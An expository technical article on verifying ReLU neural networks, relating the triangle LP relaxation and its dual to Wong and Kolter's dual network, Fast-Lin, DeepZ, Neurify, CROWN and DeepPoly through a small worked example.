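# How CROWN, DeepPoly and dual linear-programming bounds for ReLU networks are related

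## The verification problem and the triangle linear program

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a network's output has a given property for every input in a set. The usual example is an image classifier that should give the same label to an image and to every image whose pixels differ from it by at most a small amount ε. Testing can find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists. A proof needs a lower bound on the relevant output that holds for every input in the set.

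Between 2017 and 2019 several groups found ways to compute such bounds without calling an optimisation solver. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived theirs from the dual of a linear program and arranged the calculation as a "dual network" that runs from output to input. CROWN, by Huan Zhang and colleagues, and DeepPoly, by Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, make a backward pass that replaces each nonlinear unit with straight lines above and below it. Although the derivations use mostly different terms, for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, units that compute max(0, z)) all three bound the optimum of the same linear program, and most of the relationships between the methods follow from that program and its dual.

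### What has to be proved

A ReLU network alternates two steps. Each hidden layer forms weighted sums of its inputs plus a constant, which are the pre-activations z, and then applies the ReLU to each of them to get the post-activations a = max(0, z). For hidden layers k = 1, …, K, with input x:

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾,  a⁽ᵏ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ᵏ⁾),  a⁽⁰⁾ = x

The output is a linear function of the last a. For example, a network in Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses three ReLUs to compute the larger of its two inputs, because ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = max(x₁, x₂).

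*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, writes the classifier problem as a minimisation. For an input x₀ with correct label y and some other label y′, the problem is to minimise the score of y minus the score of y′ over all x within ε of x₀. If that minimum is positive for every y′, no permitted change to the input can alter the label. Properties outside image classification reduce to claims of the same sort. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies 45 prototype networks for an airborne collision avoidance system and proves, among other properties, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each claim is that a linear function f = c·a⁽ᴷ⁾ + d of the last layer has a positive minimum over a box of inputs.

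Here is an instance small enough to do by hand:

x₁, x₂ in [−1, 1]

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1.5

z₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + 1.5

f = 2·ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

Both weights in f are positive and the ReLU is convex, so f is convex and takes its maximum at a corner of the square. The corner values are 8.5 at (1, 1), 6.5 at (−1, 1), 3 at (1, −1) and 1.5 at (−1, −1). The minimum is 1, at (−0.5, −1), where z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1. No lower value is possible because a ReLU is never negative and never below its input, so f ≥ ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₂ + 3 ≥ 1. The exact range of f is therefore [1, 8.5], and the claim that f is positive on the whole square is true.

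### Why the exact problem is hard

Each ReLU is either active (z ≥ 0, output z) or inactive (z < 0, output 0). If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear on the region where those states hold, and finding the minimum there is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues point out that solvers that split on each ReLU run into this exponential growth in practice as well as in theory. Their collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each.

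Deciding whether some input violates the property is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known and most computer scientists expect none exists. Katz and colleagues stated this result in 2017, but both halves of their proof had gaps, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified and repaired. The original argument that the problem is in NP relied on guessing a violating input and checking it, without showing that one of manageable size exists. The repaired version relies on guessing the state of each ReLU and then solving one linear program, which also implies that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. The original hardness argument used a small subnetwork meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1, but the subnetwork also let other values through.

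One of the repaired constructions has exactly the form of the verification problem above, and it is short enough to give. Start from a 3-SAT formula, a list of m clauses with three literals each (variables or their negations) over n true-or-false variables; deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause is the standard NP-complete problem. Give the network one input xᵢ in [0, 1] per variable and let it compute

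N(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − tⱼ),

where tⱼ adds up, over the three literals of clause j, xᵢ for a plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. Each bracket equals |xᵢ − ½|, so the first sum reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. The second sum vanishes at such a point only if every clause contains a true literal. Hence N reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable and otherwise stays below it, and the minimum of n/2 − N(x) over the box is positive exactly when no satisfying assignment exists. A verifier that always settled the sign of that minimum would decide 3-SAT, with a single hidden layer and a single output.

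Proving the property is the complement of finding a violation, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it and several variants are coNP-complete. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, show that finding a violation stays NP-complete even for deep networks with four neurons per layer and one input in [0, 1]. The problem is easy at width 1 and open at widths 2 and 3.

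These are worst-case results, and exact solvers do finish on many real instances. Li and colleagues call a verifier complete if its answer "not verified" guarantees that a counterexample exists, and incomplete if that answer may only mean that the bound was too loose. Larger networks are usually checked with incomplete verifiers, which compute a lower bound on the minimum and succeed if it is positive. No general guarantee limits how loose the bound may be. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to certify even a constant fraction of the radius ε that a complete verifier would certify.

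### The triangle relaxation

The incomplete methods discussed here first find intermediate bounds l and u for each neuron, which provably satisfy l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the box. In the first layer these bounds are exact and can be computed directly, because p·x + q has minimum q − Σ|pᵢ| and maximum q + Σ|pᵢ| over the box [−1, 1]ⁿ. Both neurons of the small network have l = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and u = 1.5 + 2 = 3.5.

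If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active for every input and a = z. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive for every input and a = 0. These neurons are called stable, and a linear program can represent them exactly because both equations are linear. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and only unstable neurons make the problem nonconvex.

For an unstable neuron the graph of the ReLU between l and u consists of two segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains them is the triangle with those three corners. Its edges are the constraints

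a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ s(z − l) with s = u/(u − l).

Rüdiger Ehlers proposed this relaxation in 2017. The third constraint, the upper line, is the tightest linear upper bound for a ReLU on [l, u]. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) classify the triangle as the optimal convex relaxation of the ReLU, but warn that "optimal" refers to a single nonlinear constraint, not to the whole network. Even with two neurons, relaxing each ReLU optimally can fail to give the optimal convex relaxation of the network.

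The same triangle also results from relaxing the exact formulation. Sälzer and Lange describe an encoding with one integer variable t per ReLU, which is 0 if the neuron is active and 1 if it is inactive. The constraints are a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(1 − t) and a − z ≤ −l·t. With t restricted to 0 and 1, they leave only a = max(0, z). The relaxation lets t take any value between 0 and 1, so a neuron no longer has to be either active or inactive. Dividing the last two constraints by u and −l respectively and adding them eliminates t and gives a/u + (a − z)/(−l) ≤ 1, which rearranges to the upper line.

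Put together over a whole network, this is the triangle LP:

minimise c·a⁽ᴷ⁾ + d over x, z and a, subject to

- x in the input box, and a⁽⁰⁾ = x
- z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ for every hidden layer k
- a = z for every neuron with l ≥ 0, and a = 0 for every neuron with u ≤ 0
- a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ s(z − l) for every unstable neuron

Every run of the network on an input in the box satisfies all of these constraints, so the LP minimises over a set that contains every run and usually many other points. Its minimum therefore cannot exceed the true minimum. A positive LP minimum proves the property, but a negative one neither proves nor disproves it. Strictly speaking, the program is linear only when the input set has flat sides, as a box does. For balls in norms other than ℓ∞ and ℓ1, *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) still calls the program an LP for convenience, because all the other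 constraints are linear.

This list omits l ≤ z ≤ u, which Salman and colleagues include for every neuron. For an unstable neuron, the listed constraints already imply these bounds. The constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≤ s(z − l) give s(z − l) ≥ 0, so z ≥ l because s is positive. The constraints a ≥ z and a ≤ s(z − l) give z ≤ s(z − l), or (1 − s)z ≤ −sl. Since 1 − s = −l/(u − l), multiplying by u − l gives −l·z ≤ −l·u, and dividing by the positive number −l gives z ≤ u.

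Unlike the triangle, the constraint for a stable neuron (a = z or a = 0) does not contain l or u, so adding l ≤ z ≤ u to the LP can tighten it. Suppose the two ReLUs of the small network feed a third neuron, z₃ = a₁ + a₂. Its true range is [1, 5], so it is stable and active, but the triangles in the first layer allow a₁ + a₂ to reach 0.875(z₁ + z₂ + 1) = 0.875(2x₂ + 4), which is 5.25 at x₂ = 1. If an exact method has given u₃ = 5, adding z₃ ≤ 5 to the LP cuts off part of its feasible set and lowers its maximum of a₃ from 5.25 to 5. The extra constraint matters only when l or u is tighter than what the constraints on earlier layers already imply.

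### Fixed bounds and recursive bounds

The triangle LP takes l and u as given. Narrowing the interval [l, u] gives a triangle that lies inside the original one, so tighter intermediate bounds can never loosen the LP's bound. In the small network, using the valid but loose interval [−1, 4] for both neurons would change the upper line to 0.8(z + 1) and raise the LP's upper bound on f from 8.75, the value derived below, to 9.2.

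In a network with several hidden layers, people use the same name for two different programs. In the fixed-bounds LP, some faster method supplies l and u for every neuron, and a solver solves the LP exactly only for the final objective. The recursive LP uses the triangle LP for the intermediate bounds too. It minimises and maximises each second-layer pre-activation subject to the first layer's constraints, uses the resulting l and u to define the triangles for the third layer's problems, and continues this way to the output. Salman and colleagues ran both, calling the first LP-LAST and the second LP-ALL, and took the fixed bounds for LP-LAST from Wong and Kolter's algorithm.

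The recursion needs two linear programs per neuron, and practical networks can have millions of neurons. Problems within a layer are independent, so Salman and colleagues could spread them over a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, but the layers must be solved in order. The recursive LP is at least as tight as a fixed-bounds LP whose l and u are looser than its own. The fixed-bounds LP can be tighter if its bounds come from something stronger than the triangle, such as an exact solver on the early layers. A claim that a fast method "matches the LP" therefore needs to specify which LP. With one hidden layer the two programs coincide, because l and u are exact.

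### Duality

Verification requires a lower bound on the minimum of the triangle LP, but a feasible point gives only an upper bound. Linear programming duality provides lower bounds.

Take the problem of minimising v + 2w subject to v + w ≥ 3, w ≥ 1 and v ≥ 0. Two ways of adding up the constraints give

v + 2w = (v) + 2·(w) ≥ 0 + 2·1 = 2

v + 2w = (v + w) + (w) ≥ 3 + 1 = 4

Both lines are proofs that hold for every feasible v and w. The numbers by which each constraint enters the sum are its multipliers, here (0, 2, 1) in the first line and (1, 1, 0) in the second. A set of multipliers is dual feasible if none of them is negative and the left-hand sides of the weighted constraints add up to the objective. In general, if the problem is to minimise c·v subject to Av ≥ b, then any y ≥ 0 with Aᵀy = c gives c·v = y·(Av) ≥ y·b for every feasible v. Every dual feasible solution therefore gives a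 lower bound on the optimum, a result called weak duality. Constraints that are equations may have multipliers of either sign, because an equation stays true when multiplied by a negative number.

Finding the best such bound is itself a linear program, called the dual. The bound in the second line above cannot be improved, because the feasible point v = 2, w = 1 has value exactly 4. By strong duality, whenever a linear program has a finite optimum, some dual feasible solution attains it. The triangle LP always has a finite optimum, since any actual run of the network is feasible and the box keeps every variable bounded. Salman and colleagues prove strong duality for a wider family of relaxations, which may use convex and concave functions in place of the lines, provided that those functions have bounded slope between l and u.

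Verification relies mostly on weak duality, because any feasible dual multipliers give a proven bound, however they are chosen. A verifier can therefore set them by a simple rule, or stop a dual solver early, and still have a valid bound. By strong duality, the best multipliers attain the optimum of the linear program, so the gap between that optimum and the current bound is the most that better multipliers could gain.

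### The LP range of the small network

In the small network the multipliers are easy to find. For the lower bound, use a₁ ≥ 0 once, a₁ ≥ z₁ once and a₂ ≥ z₂ once:

2a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0 + z₁ + z₂ = 2x₂ + 3 ≥ 1

The run at x = (−0.5, −1) is feasible and has the value 1, so the LP minimum is 1, equal to the true minimum. The two minima agree because the network has one hidden layer and both output weights are positive, so minimising f pushes each a down to the bottom of its triangle, which is the ReLU itself. With a negative output weight or a deeper network, the LP minimum would also depend on the upper lines.

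The maximum already needs them. Using the upper line twice for a₁ and once for a₂ gives

2a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.75(z₁ + 0.5) + 0.875(z₂ + 0.5) = 0.875x₁ + 2.625x₂ + 5.25 ≤ 8.75

At x = (1, 1) the LP can reach this value with a₁ = 3.5 and a₂ = 1.75, so its maximum is 8.75, while the true maximum is 8.5. The upper line touches the ReLU only at z = l and z = u. Here z₁ = 3.5 equals u and adds no error, but z₂ = 1.5 lies between l and u, where the line is at 0.875 × 2 = 1.75 and the ReLU is at 1.5, and this difference of 0.25 is the whole gap. The two neurons cannot both be at u, because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₂ + 3 never exceeds 5. Relaxing each ReLU separately therefore makes the bound loose.

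So the triangle LP proves that f is positive by a comfortable margin. The function f also stays below 8.6, but the LP does not prove this. Interval arithmetic, which ignores the shared inputs, gives the bounds [0, 10.5].

Suboptimal multipliers still give valid bounds. A multiplier of 2 on a₁ ≥ z₁ and 0 on a₁ ≥ 0 yields f ≥ 2z₁ + z₂ = x₁ + 3x₂ + 4.5 ≥ 0.5. This proves that f is positive, although the bound is only half the LP optimum. On a network with thousands of unstable neurons, nobody can pick the multipliers by inspection, so a fast method needs a rule for setting them.

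## 2017–2018: Wong and Kolter's dual network, and Fast-Lin

Wong and Kolter (2017) derived one such rule in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They wanted a bound that they could compute for every training image and differentiate with respect to the network's weights, so that training would raise the guaranteed bound. Solving a linear program for each image and each wrong label was far too slow. They instead wrote down the dual of the triangle LP and found that the dual's constraints have the same layered structure as the network, so one pass from output to input gives a dual feasible solution.

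### Deriving the dual

Wong and Kolter attach a multiplier to each constraint. The vector ν⁽ᵏ⁾, whose entries may have either sign, goes with the equation z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾. Each unstable neuron has three further multipliers, none of them negative: μ for a ≥ 0, τ for a ≥ z, and λ for the upper line, multiplied through by u − l so that it reads (u − l)a − uz ≤ −ul. Adding the weighted constraints to the objective gives

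L = c·a⁽ᴷ⁾ + d + Σₖ ν⁽ᵏ⁾·(z⁽ᵏ⁾ − W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ − b⁽ᵏ⁾) + Σ [−μa + τ(z − a) + λ((u − l)a − uz + ul)],

where the last sum runs over the unstable neurons. At a feasible point the ν terms vanish and the terms in the last sum are zero or negative, so L ≤ f there. The minimum of L over all x in the box and all real z and a, feasible or not, is therefore a lower bound on the LP optimum.

Because z and a now range over all real numbers, that minimum is −∞ unless the coefficient of each of them is zero. Write ν̂⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ᵀν⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ for what arrives at layer k from the layer above it, with ν̂⁽ᴷ⁾ = −c at the last hidden layer. For an unstable neuron the two conditions are

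(u − l)λ − μ − τ = ν̂  (coefficient of a)

ν = uλ − τ  (coefficient of z)

In the paper's appendix, the second condition has μ in place of τ. This must be a mistake, since μ is the dual variable for the constraint a ≥ 0, which does not contain z. For an active neuron, a and z are the same variable, so the condition is ν = ν̂. For an inactive neuron, a is 0, so the condition is ν = 0.

The calculation runs backwards, so ν̂ is already known at each neuron and only λ, μ and τ remain to be chosen. If ν̂ is positive, Wong and Kolter put all of it on the upper line by setting λ = ν̂/(u − l) and μ = τ = 0, which gives ν = sν̂. If ν̂ is negative, they set λ = 0 and divide |ν̂| between the two lower edges of the triangle, with τ = α|ν̂| and μ = (1 − α)|ν̂| for some α between 0 and 1, which gives ν = αν̂. The free parameter α is the slope of the lower line, because adding α times a ≥ z to 1 − α times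 a ≥ 0 gives a ≥ αz.

Wong and Kolter's dual does not use the upper line and a lower edge at the same neuron. They justify this by complementarity, the rule that at the optimum a constraint has a nonzero multiplier only if it holds with equality, and argue that the upper line and a lower edge cannot both hold with equality. In fact they can, at the corners (l, 0) and (u, u) of the triangle. But combining them there only reproduces z ≥ l or z ≤ u, which matter only when l or u is tighter than the triangle LP's own bounds, for example because an exact solver supplied it. The best J over α can then fall short of the LP optimum, but the bound is valid either way.

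### The dual network

What is left of L after the coefficients vanish is a constant and a linear function of x, whose minimum over the box has a closed form. The whole calculation, for a box with centre x₀ and radius ε, is as follows:

- Start with ν̂⁽ᴷ⁾ = −c.
- At each neuron, set ν = 0 if it is inactive and ν = ν̂ if it is active. If it is unstable, set ν = sν̂ when ν̂ ≥ 0 and ν = αν̂ when ν̂ < 0.
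- Pass to the layer before with ν̂⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀν⁽ᵏ⁾, down to ν̂⁽⁰⁾ at the input.
- Return J = d − Σₖ ν⁽ᵏ⁾·b⁽ᵏ⁾ − x₀·ν̂⁽⁰⁾ − ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁ + Σ l·max(ν, 0), where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values and the last sum runs over the unstable neurons.

The last term comes from the upper lines. Each contributes λul, and with λ = ν̂/(u − l) this equals l·sν̂ = lν. This is never positive, because l is negative, so every use of an upper line lowers the bound. For perturbations bounded in another norm, the only change is that the term ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁ uses the corresponding dual norm.

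Wong and Kolter call this calculation a dual network because it has linear layers, with the original weight matrices transposed, and an activation function between them. It closely resembles backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, which also multiplies by Wᵀ at each layer and, at each ReLU, multiplies by 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The dual network differs only at unstable neurons, where the factor is s or α. If no neuron is unstable, f is linear over the input box, −ν̂⁽⁰⁾ is its gradient, and J is f(x₀) minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is the exact minimum of f over the box.

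The small network of the previous section has c = (2, 1), d = 0, x₀ = 0, ε = 1, both constants equal to 1.5 and s = 3.5/4 = 0.875 for both neurons. With α = s,

ν̂⁽¹⁾ = (−2, −1)

ν⁽¹⁾ = (−1.75, −0.875)

ν̂⁽⁰⁾ = (−1.75 + 0.875, −1.75 − 0.875) = (−0.875, −2.625)

J = 1.5 × 2.625 − (0.875 + 2.625) = 0.4375

Minimising −f gives the upper bound and reverses the sign of every ν. Both entries of ν⁽¹⁾ are now positive, so the last term is −0.5 × 2.625 = −1.3125, and J = −3.9375 − 3.5 − 1.3125 = −8.75. Hence f lies between 0.4375 and 8.75. The upper bound equals the LP maximum and does not depend on α, because maximising with positive output weights uses only the upper lines. The lower bound is below the LP minimum of 1, but choosing α = 0.5 for the first neuron and α = 1 for the second would raise it to 1.

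### Why α = u/(u − l)

Wong and Kolter proved that solving the dual means maximising J over all the slopes α. In practice, instead of maximising, they set α = s = u/(u − l) at every unstable neuron, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper line.

Setting α = s saves a great deal of computation. With a general α, the step from ν̂ to ν depends on the sign of ν̂, and therefore on the objective, so each quantity to be bounded needs its own backward pass. With α = s, the factor is the same for both signs, and the step becomes ν = Dν̂, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 0, 1 or s. D depends only on l and u. Negating the objective negates every ν, so one pass gives both the lower and upper bounds. The matrix products can also be stored and extended one layer at a time.

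In an appendix, Wong and Kolter give a second reason. They rewrite the dual using conjugate functions and describe α = s as the largest slope that adds no penalty term for the neuron itself. But their formula keeps only the positive part of the penalty, and when ν̂ < 0 and α > s, the expression inside reduces to −u(1 − α)|ν̂|, which is never positive, so the neuron's own term is zero for every α between 0 and 1. The slope therefore matters only through ν in the rest of J, and nothing there makes s the best choice in general. In the example, α = 1 at both neurons gives the bound of 0.5 found earlier, which is better than 0.4375.

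### Building the intermediate bounds

The dual network needs lower and upper bounds l and u on every neuron's pre-activation before it can bound the output. J can also be used to compute these, because it bounds any linear function of a layer's post-activations, and each pre-activation in the next layer is such a function. The first hidden layer's bounds are exact and determine its matrix D. The dual network uses D to compute l and u for the second layer, then repeats the process layer by layer up to the output.

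Suppose the two ReLUs of the small network also feed a neuron z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 2, whose exact range is [−1, 3]. Starting from ν̂⁽¹⁾ = (−1, −1), the dual network with α = s gives l₃ = −2 + 2.625 − 1.75 = −1.125. Reversing the signs gives u₃ = 3.25. The triangle LP would give −1 and 3.25. Bounds on later layers then use the wider interval, so the upper line at z₃ has slope 3.25/4.375 = 0.743 instead of the 0.765 that the LP's interval would give. Looseness in the early layers accumulates in this way, even though each J is a valid dual bound for its own LP.

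Interval arithmetic would take less computation, but its bounds are much too loose for deep networks. Wong and Kolter tried it on a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two inputs that could each move by 0.05. One output stayed within [1.81, 1.85], but its interval bounds were [−11.68, 13.47]. Their relaxation tracked the true output set closely.

The layer-by-layer construction still takes the most computation. The algorithm has to push an identity matrix through the network, which amounts to one forward pass per input dimension, and make another pass for every unstable neuron, because the last term of J depends on ν at each of them separately. Wong and Kolter described this as the step that scales worst and judged it infeasible at the time for images of ImageNet size. The method worked on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. A convolutional network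 trained against the bound had a test error of 1.80%, and the bound guaranteed that no perturbation of up to 0.1 per pixel could raise the error above 5.82%. The strongest attack they tried raised it to 4.11%. With ordinary training, the same architecture had a test error of 1.07%, but the attack raised this to 81.68% and the bound gave no guarantee.

### Fast-Lin: the same bound without a dual

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, derived a bound with no linear program and no multipliers. Their method, Fast-Lin, replaces each unstable ReLU by a pair of parallel lines:

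sz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ s(z − l)

To bound f from below, take the lower line wherever a post-activation has a positive weight and the upper line wherever the weight is negative. Both lines have the slope s, so the choice affects only the constant. The result is a linear function of the layer's pre-activations, and hence of the post-activations one layer earlier, where the same replacement applies again. In matrix form, with the same D as before,

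A⁽ᴷ⁾ = cᵀD⁽ᴷ⁾,  A⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾W⁽ᵏ⁾D⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾,  A⁽⁰⁾ = A⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾

Each time the method takes an upper line, it adds −Al to the constant. For the lower bound, Weng and colleagues store the values of l used in these terms in a matrix H, at the unstable neurons with A < 0. For the upper bound, they store them in a matrix T, at the unstable neurons with A > 0. The final linear function of x has a closed-form minimum over a ball in any ℓp norm. They compute l and u for the hidden layers one layer at a time, as Wong and Kolter do.

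Comparing the two recursions shows that A⁽ᵏ⁾ is −ν⁽ᵏ⁾ written as a row. At the last hidden layer, ν⁽ᴷ⁾ = D⁽ᴷ⁾(−c), which is −A⁽ᴷ⁾. If the claim holds at layer k, then ν⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = D⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾W⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀν⁽ᵏ⁾ is minus A⁽ᵏ⁾W⁽ᵏ⁾D⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, which is −A⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. At the input, A⁽⁰⁾ is −ν̂⁽⁰⁾. Each part of J then has a counterpart in Fast-Lin:

| Part of the lower bound | Dual network, α = s | Fast-Lin | Lower bound on f | Upper bound on f |
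|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the box | −x₀·ν̂⁽⁰⁾ | A⁽⁰⁾x₀ | 0 | 0 |
| Radius of the box | −ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁ | −ε‖A⁽⁰⁾‖₁ | −3.5 | +3.5 |
| Constants of the network | d − Σ ν⁽ᵏ⁾·b⁽ᵏ⁾ | d + Σ A⁽ᵏ⁾b⁽ᵏ⁾ | 3.9375 | 3.9375 |
| Upper lines | Σ l·max(ν, 0) | −Σ A·l where A < 0 | 0 | 1.3125 |
| Total | | | 0.4375 | 8.75 |

For the upper bound on f, the radius term changes sign and the last row collects −A·l over the unstable neurons with A > 0 instead. Written out as Fast-Lin would do it, the lower bound in the example reads

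f ≥ 1.75z₁ + 0.875z₂ = 0.875x₁ + 2.625x₂ + 3.9375 ≥ 0.4375

The upper bound uses only upper lines, so it is the same calculation that gave the LP maximum of 8.75 in the previous section.

The equality also holds at the hidden layers. Both methods compute the same exact bounds at the first layer, so they form the same D there and compute the same l and u for the second layer. The same argument applies to each later layer.

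Weng and colleagues noted that the two frameworks "coincidentally produce the same procedure" for the layer-wise bounds, and wrote that they had chosen their own lines for computational efficiency. The agreement is hardly a coincidence, because, as derived above, a dual multiplier on the upper line and a substitution of the upper line are the same operation, and α = s makes the lower lines agree too. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), places Wong and Kolter's method among the dual optimisation methods and Fast-Lin among those that combine search with reachability, but also notes that the two are identical for this α.

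The two methods give the same bound when they are applied to the same linear function of the network's outputs. To certify a label, Fast-Lin could bound the correct class's score from below and the other class's score from above, then subtract. Weng and colleagues recommend bounding the difference between the scores directly, which is tighter and is also the objective in Wong and Kolter's LP. To find the largest certifiable ε, Weng and colleagues use binary search, while Wong and Kolter use Newton's method.

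Avoiding the solver greatly reduces running time. On a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer and ℓ∞ perturbations, Fast-Lin took 156 milliseconds per image on one CPU core, compared with 20.8 seconds for the linear-programming baseline of Weng and colleagues.

### DeepZ and Neurify

Two other verifiers from 2018 use the same pair of lines, and the authors of each chose the slope s for a different reason.

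Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. It represents every variable in the network as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, each ranging over [−1, 1]. Variables can share symbols, which lets the method track how they depend on one another. The set of values that these expressions can take together is a zonotope. In the plane of z and a, a single unstable ReLU becomes a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two parallel sides whose slope can vary. DeepZ uses the slope that minimises the parallelogram's area. Below s the area is (1 − slope)·u(u − l), which falls as the slope rises, and above s it is slope·(−l)(u − l), which grows with the slope, so the minimum is at s, where the area is −lu.

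*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents Neurify, which keeps a lower and an upper linear expression in the inputs for each neuron. Neurify uses the resulting bounds to decide which unstable neurons to split into an active and an inactive case, and passes the cases to a linear solver. Wang and colleagues justify their slope on the grounds that it minimizes the largest distance between the line and the ReLU. A lower line αz lies (1 − α)u below the ReLU at z = u and α(−l) below it at z = l. The larger of these errors is smallest when they are equal, which happens at α = s. In the small network, both errors are then 0.4375.

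These criteria apply to each neuron separately and do not depend on the objective. The triangle has area −lu/2, and the parallelogram has twice that area because it contains points that the triangle excludes, such as a negative a when z is negative. Liu and colleagues also describe the parallel relaxation as looser than the triangle. CROWN and DeepPoly dropped the requirement that the lines be parallel and chose α separately for each neuron.

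Using the same lines does not by itself guarantee the same final bounds, since the order of the computation could matter. For DeepZ and Fast-Lin the final bounds do agree in exact arithmetic. DeepZ writes an unstable post-activation as a = sz + m + m·e, where m = −sl/2 and e is a new noise symbol. The lower line is e = −1 and the upper line is e = 1. When DeepZ minimises the output, e goes to whichever end the sign of its coefficient dictates, and that sign is the one by which Fast-Lin picks its line. In the example m = 0.21875, and

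f = 0.875x₁ + 2.625x₂ + 4.59375 + 0.4375e₁ + 0.21875e₂,

which ranges over [4.59375 − 4.15625, 4.59375 + 4.15625] = [0.4375, 8.75].

Singh and colleagues report that DeepZ was as precise as Fast-Lin on one MNIST network with 610 hidden units and ran up to 2.5 times faster, but they do not prove that the two methods always give the same bounds. DeepZ also rounds outwards to guard against floating-point error, which Fast-Lin does not, so the computed bounds can differ slightly. Salman and colleagues state more broadly, in an appendix, that DeepZ and Fast-Lin give numerically identical bounds, and that Neurify and Fast-Lin produce the same results.

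That claim needs a qualification for Neurify. Wang and colleagues say only that Fast-Lin uses a similar relaxation, and their main formula computes two slopes, one from the range of the lower expression and one from the range of the upper expression. The two expressions, and therefore the slopes, are the same at the first hidden layer but differ at the neuron z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 2. There the lower expression ranges over [−1.125, 2.375] and the upper one over [−0.25, 3.25], which gives slopes of 0.679 and 0.929, whereas Fast-Lin uses 0.743 for both. Taken literally, Neurify's formula then gives a lower bound of −0.763 on a₃, and Fast-Lin gives −0.836. After stating the formula, Wang and colleagues simplify to a single expression with a single range [l, u], and in that form the lines are the same as Fast-Lin's.

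## 2018–2019: CROWN and DeepPoly

The two papers that dropped Fast-Lin's requirement that the bounding lines be parallel appeared within a few months of each other. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN as a generalisation of Fast-Lin in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) developed DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, using abstract interpretation, a theory from program analysis. The calculations in the two methods are almost the same for ReLU networks.

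### CROWN's backward pass

Zhang and colleagues require only that each neuron's activation function has a line below it and a line above it on the whole interval [l, u]. For an unstable ReLU, they use αz below and s(z − l) above. They also allow a steeper upper line through (l, 0), which gives a looser bound.

CROWN computes a lower bound on f = c·a⁽ᴷ⁾ + d by propagating a row of coefficients from the output back to the input. Â⁽ᵏ⁾ denotes the coefficients of layer k's post-activations and A⁽ᵏ⁾ those of its pre-activations.

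1. Start with Â⁽ᴷ⁾ = cᵀ and the constant d.
2. At layer k, build a diagonal matrix D⁽ᵏ⁾ with entry 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. For an unstable neuron the entry depends on a sign test: α if its coefficient in Â⁽ᵏ⁾ is positive or zero, and s if it is negative.
3. Set A⁽ᵏ⁾ = Â⁽ᵏ⁾D⁽ᵏ⁾. For every unstable neuron with a negative coefficient, add the intercept −A·l to the constant. Then add A⁽ᵏ⁾b⁽ᵏ⁾.
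4. Set Â⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾W⁽ᵏ⁾ and return to step 2 for the next layer down, stopping at Â⁽⁰⁾.
5. Return Â⁽⁰⁾x₀ − ε‖Â⁽⁰⁾‖_q plus the constant.

The last step computes the exact minimum of a linear function over the ℓp ball of radius ε. The norm term uses the exponent q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so q is 1 for a box. The upper bound swaps the two cases in the sign test, takes the intercepts where the coefficient is positive, and adds the norm term. Zhang and colleagues write Ω for the coefficients in the lower pass and Λ for those in the upper pass.

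On the small network, l = −0.5 and u = 3.5 for both neurons, and CROWN's rule, derived below, sets α = 1. The lower pass starts from (2, 1). Both coefficients are positive, so D is the identity, and

f ≥ 2z₁ + z₂ = x₁ + 3x₂ + 4.5 ≥ 0.5

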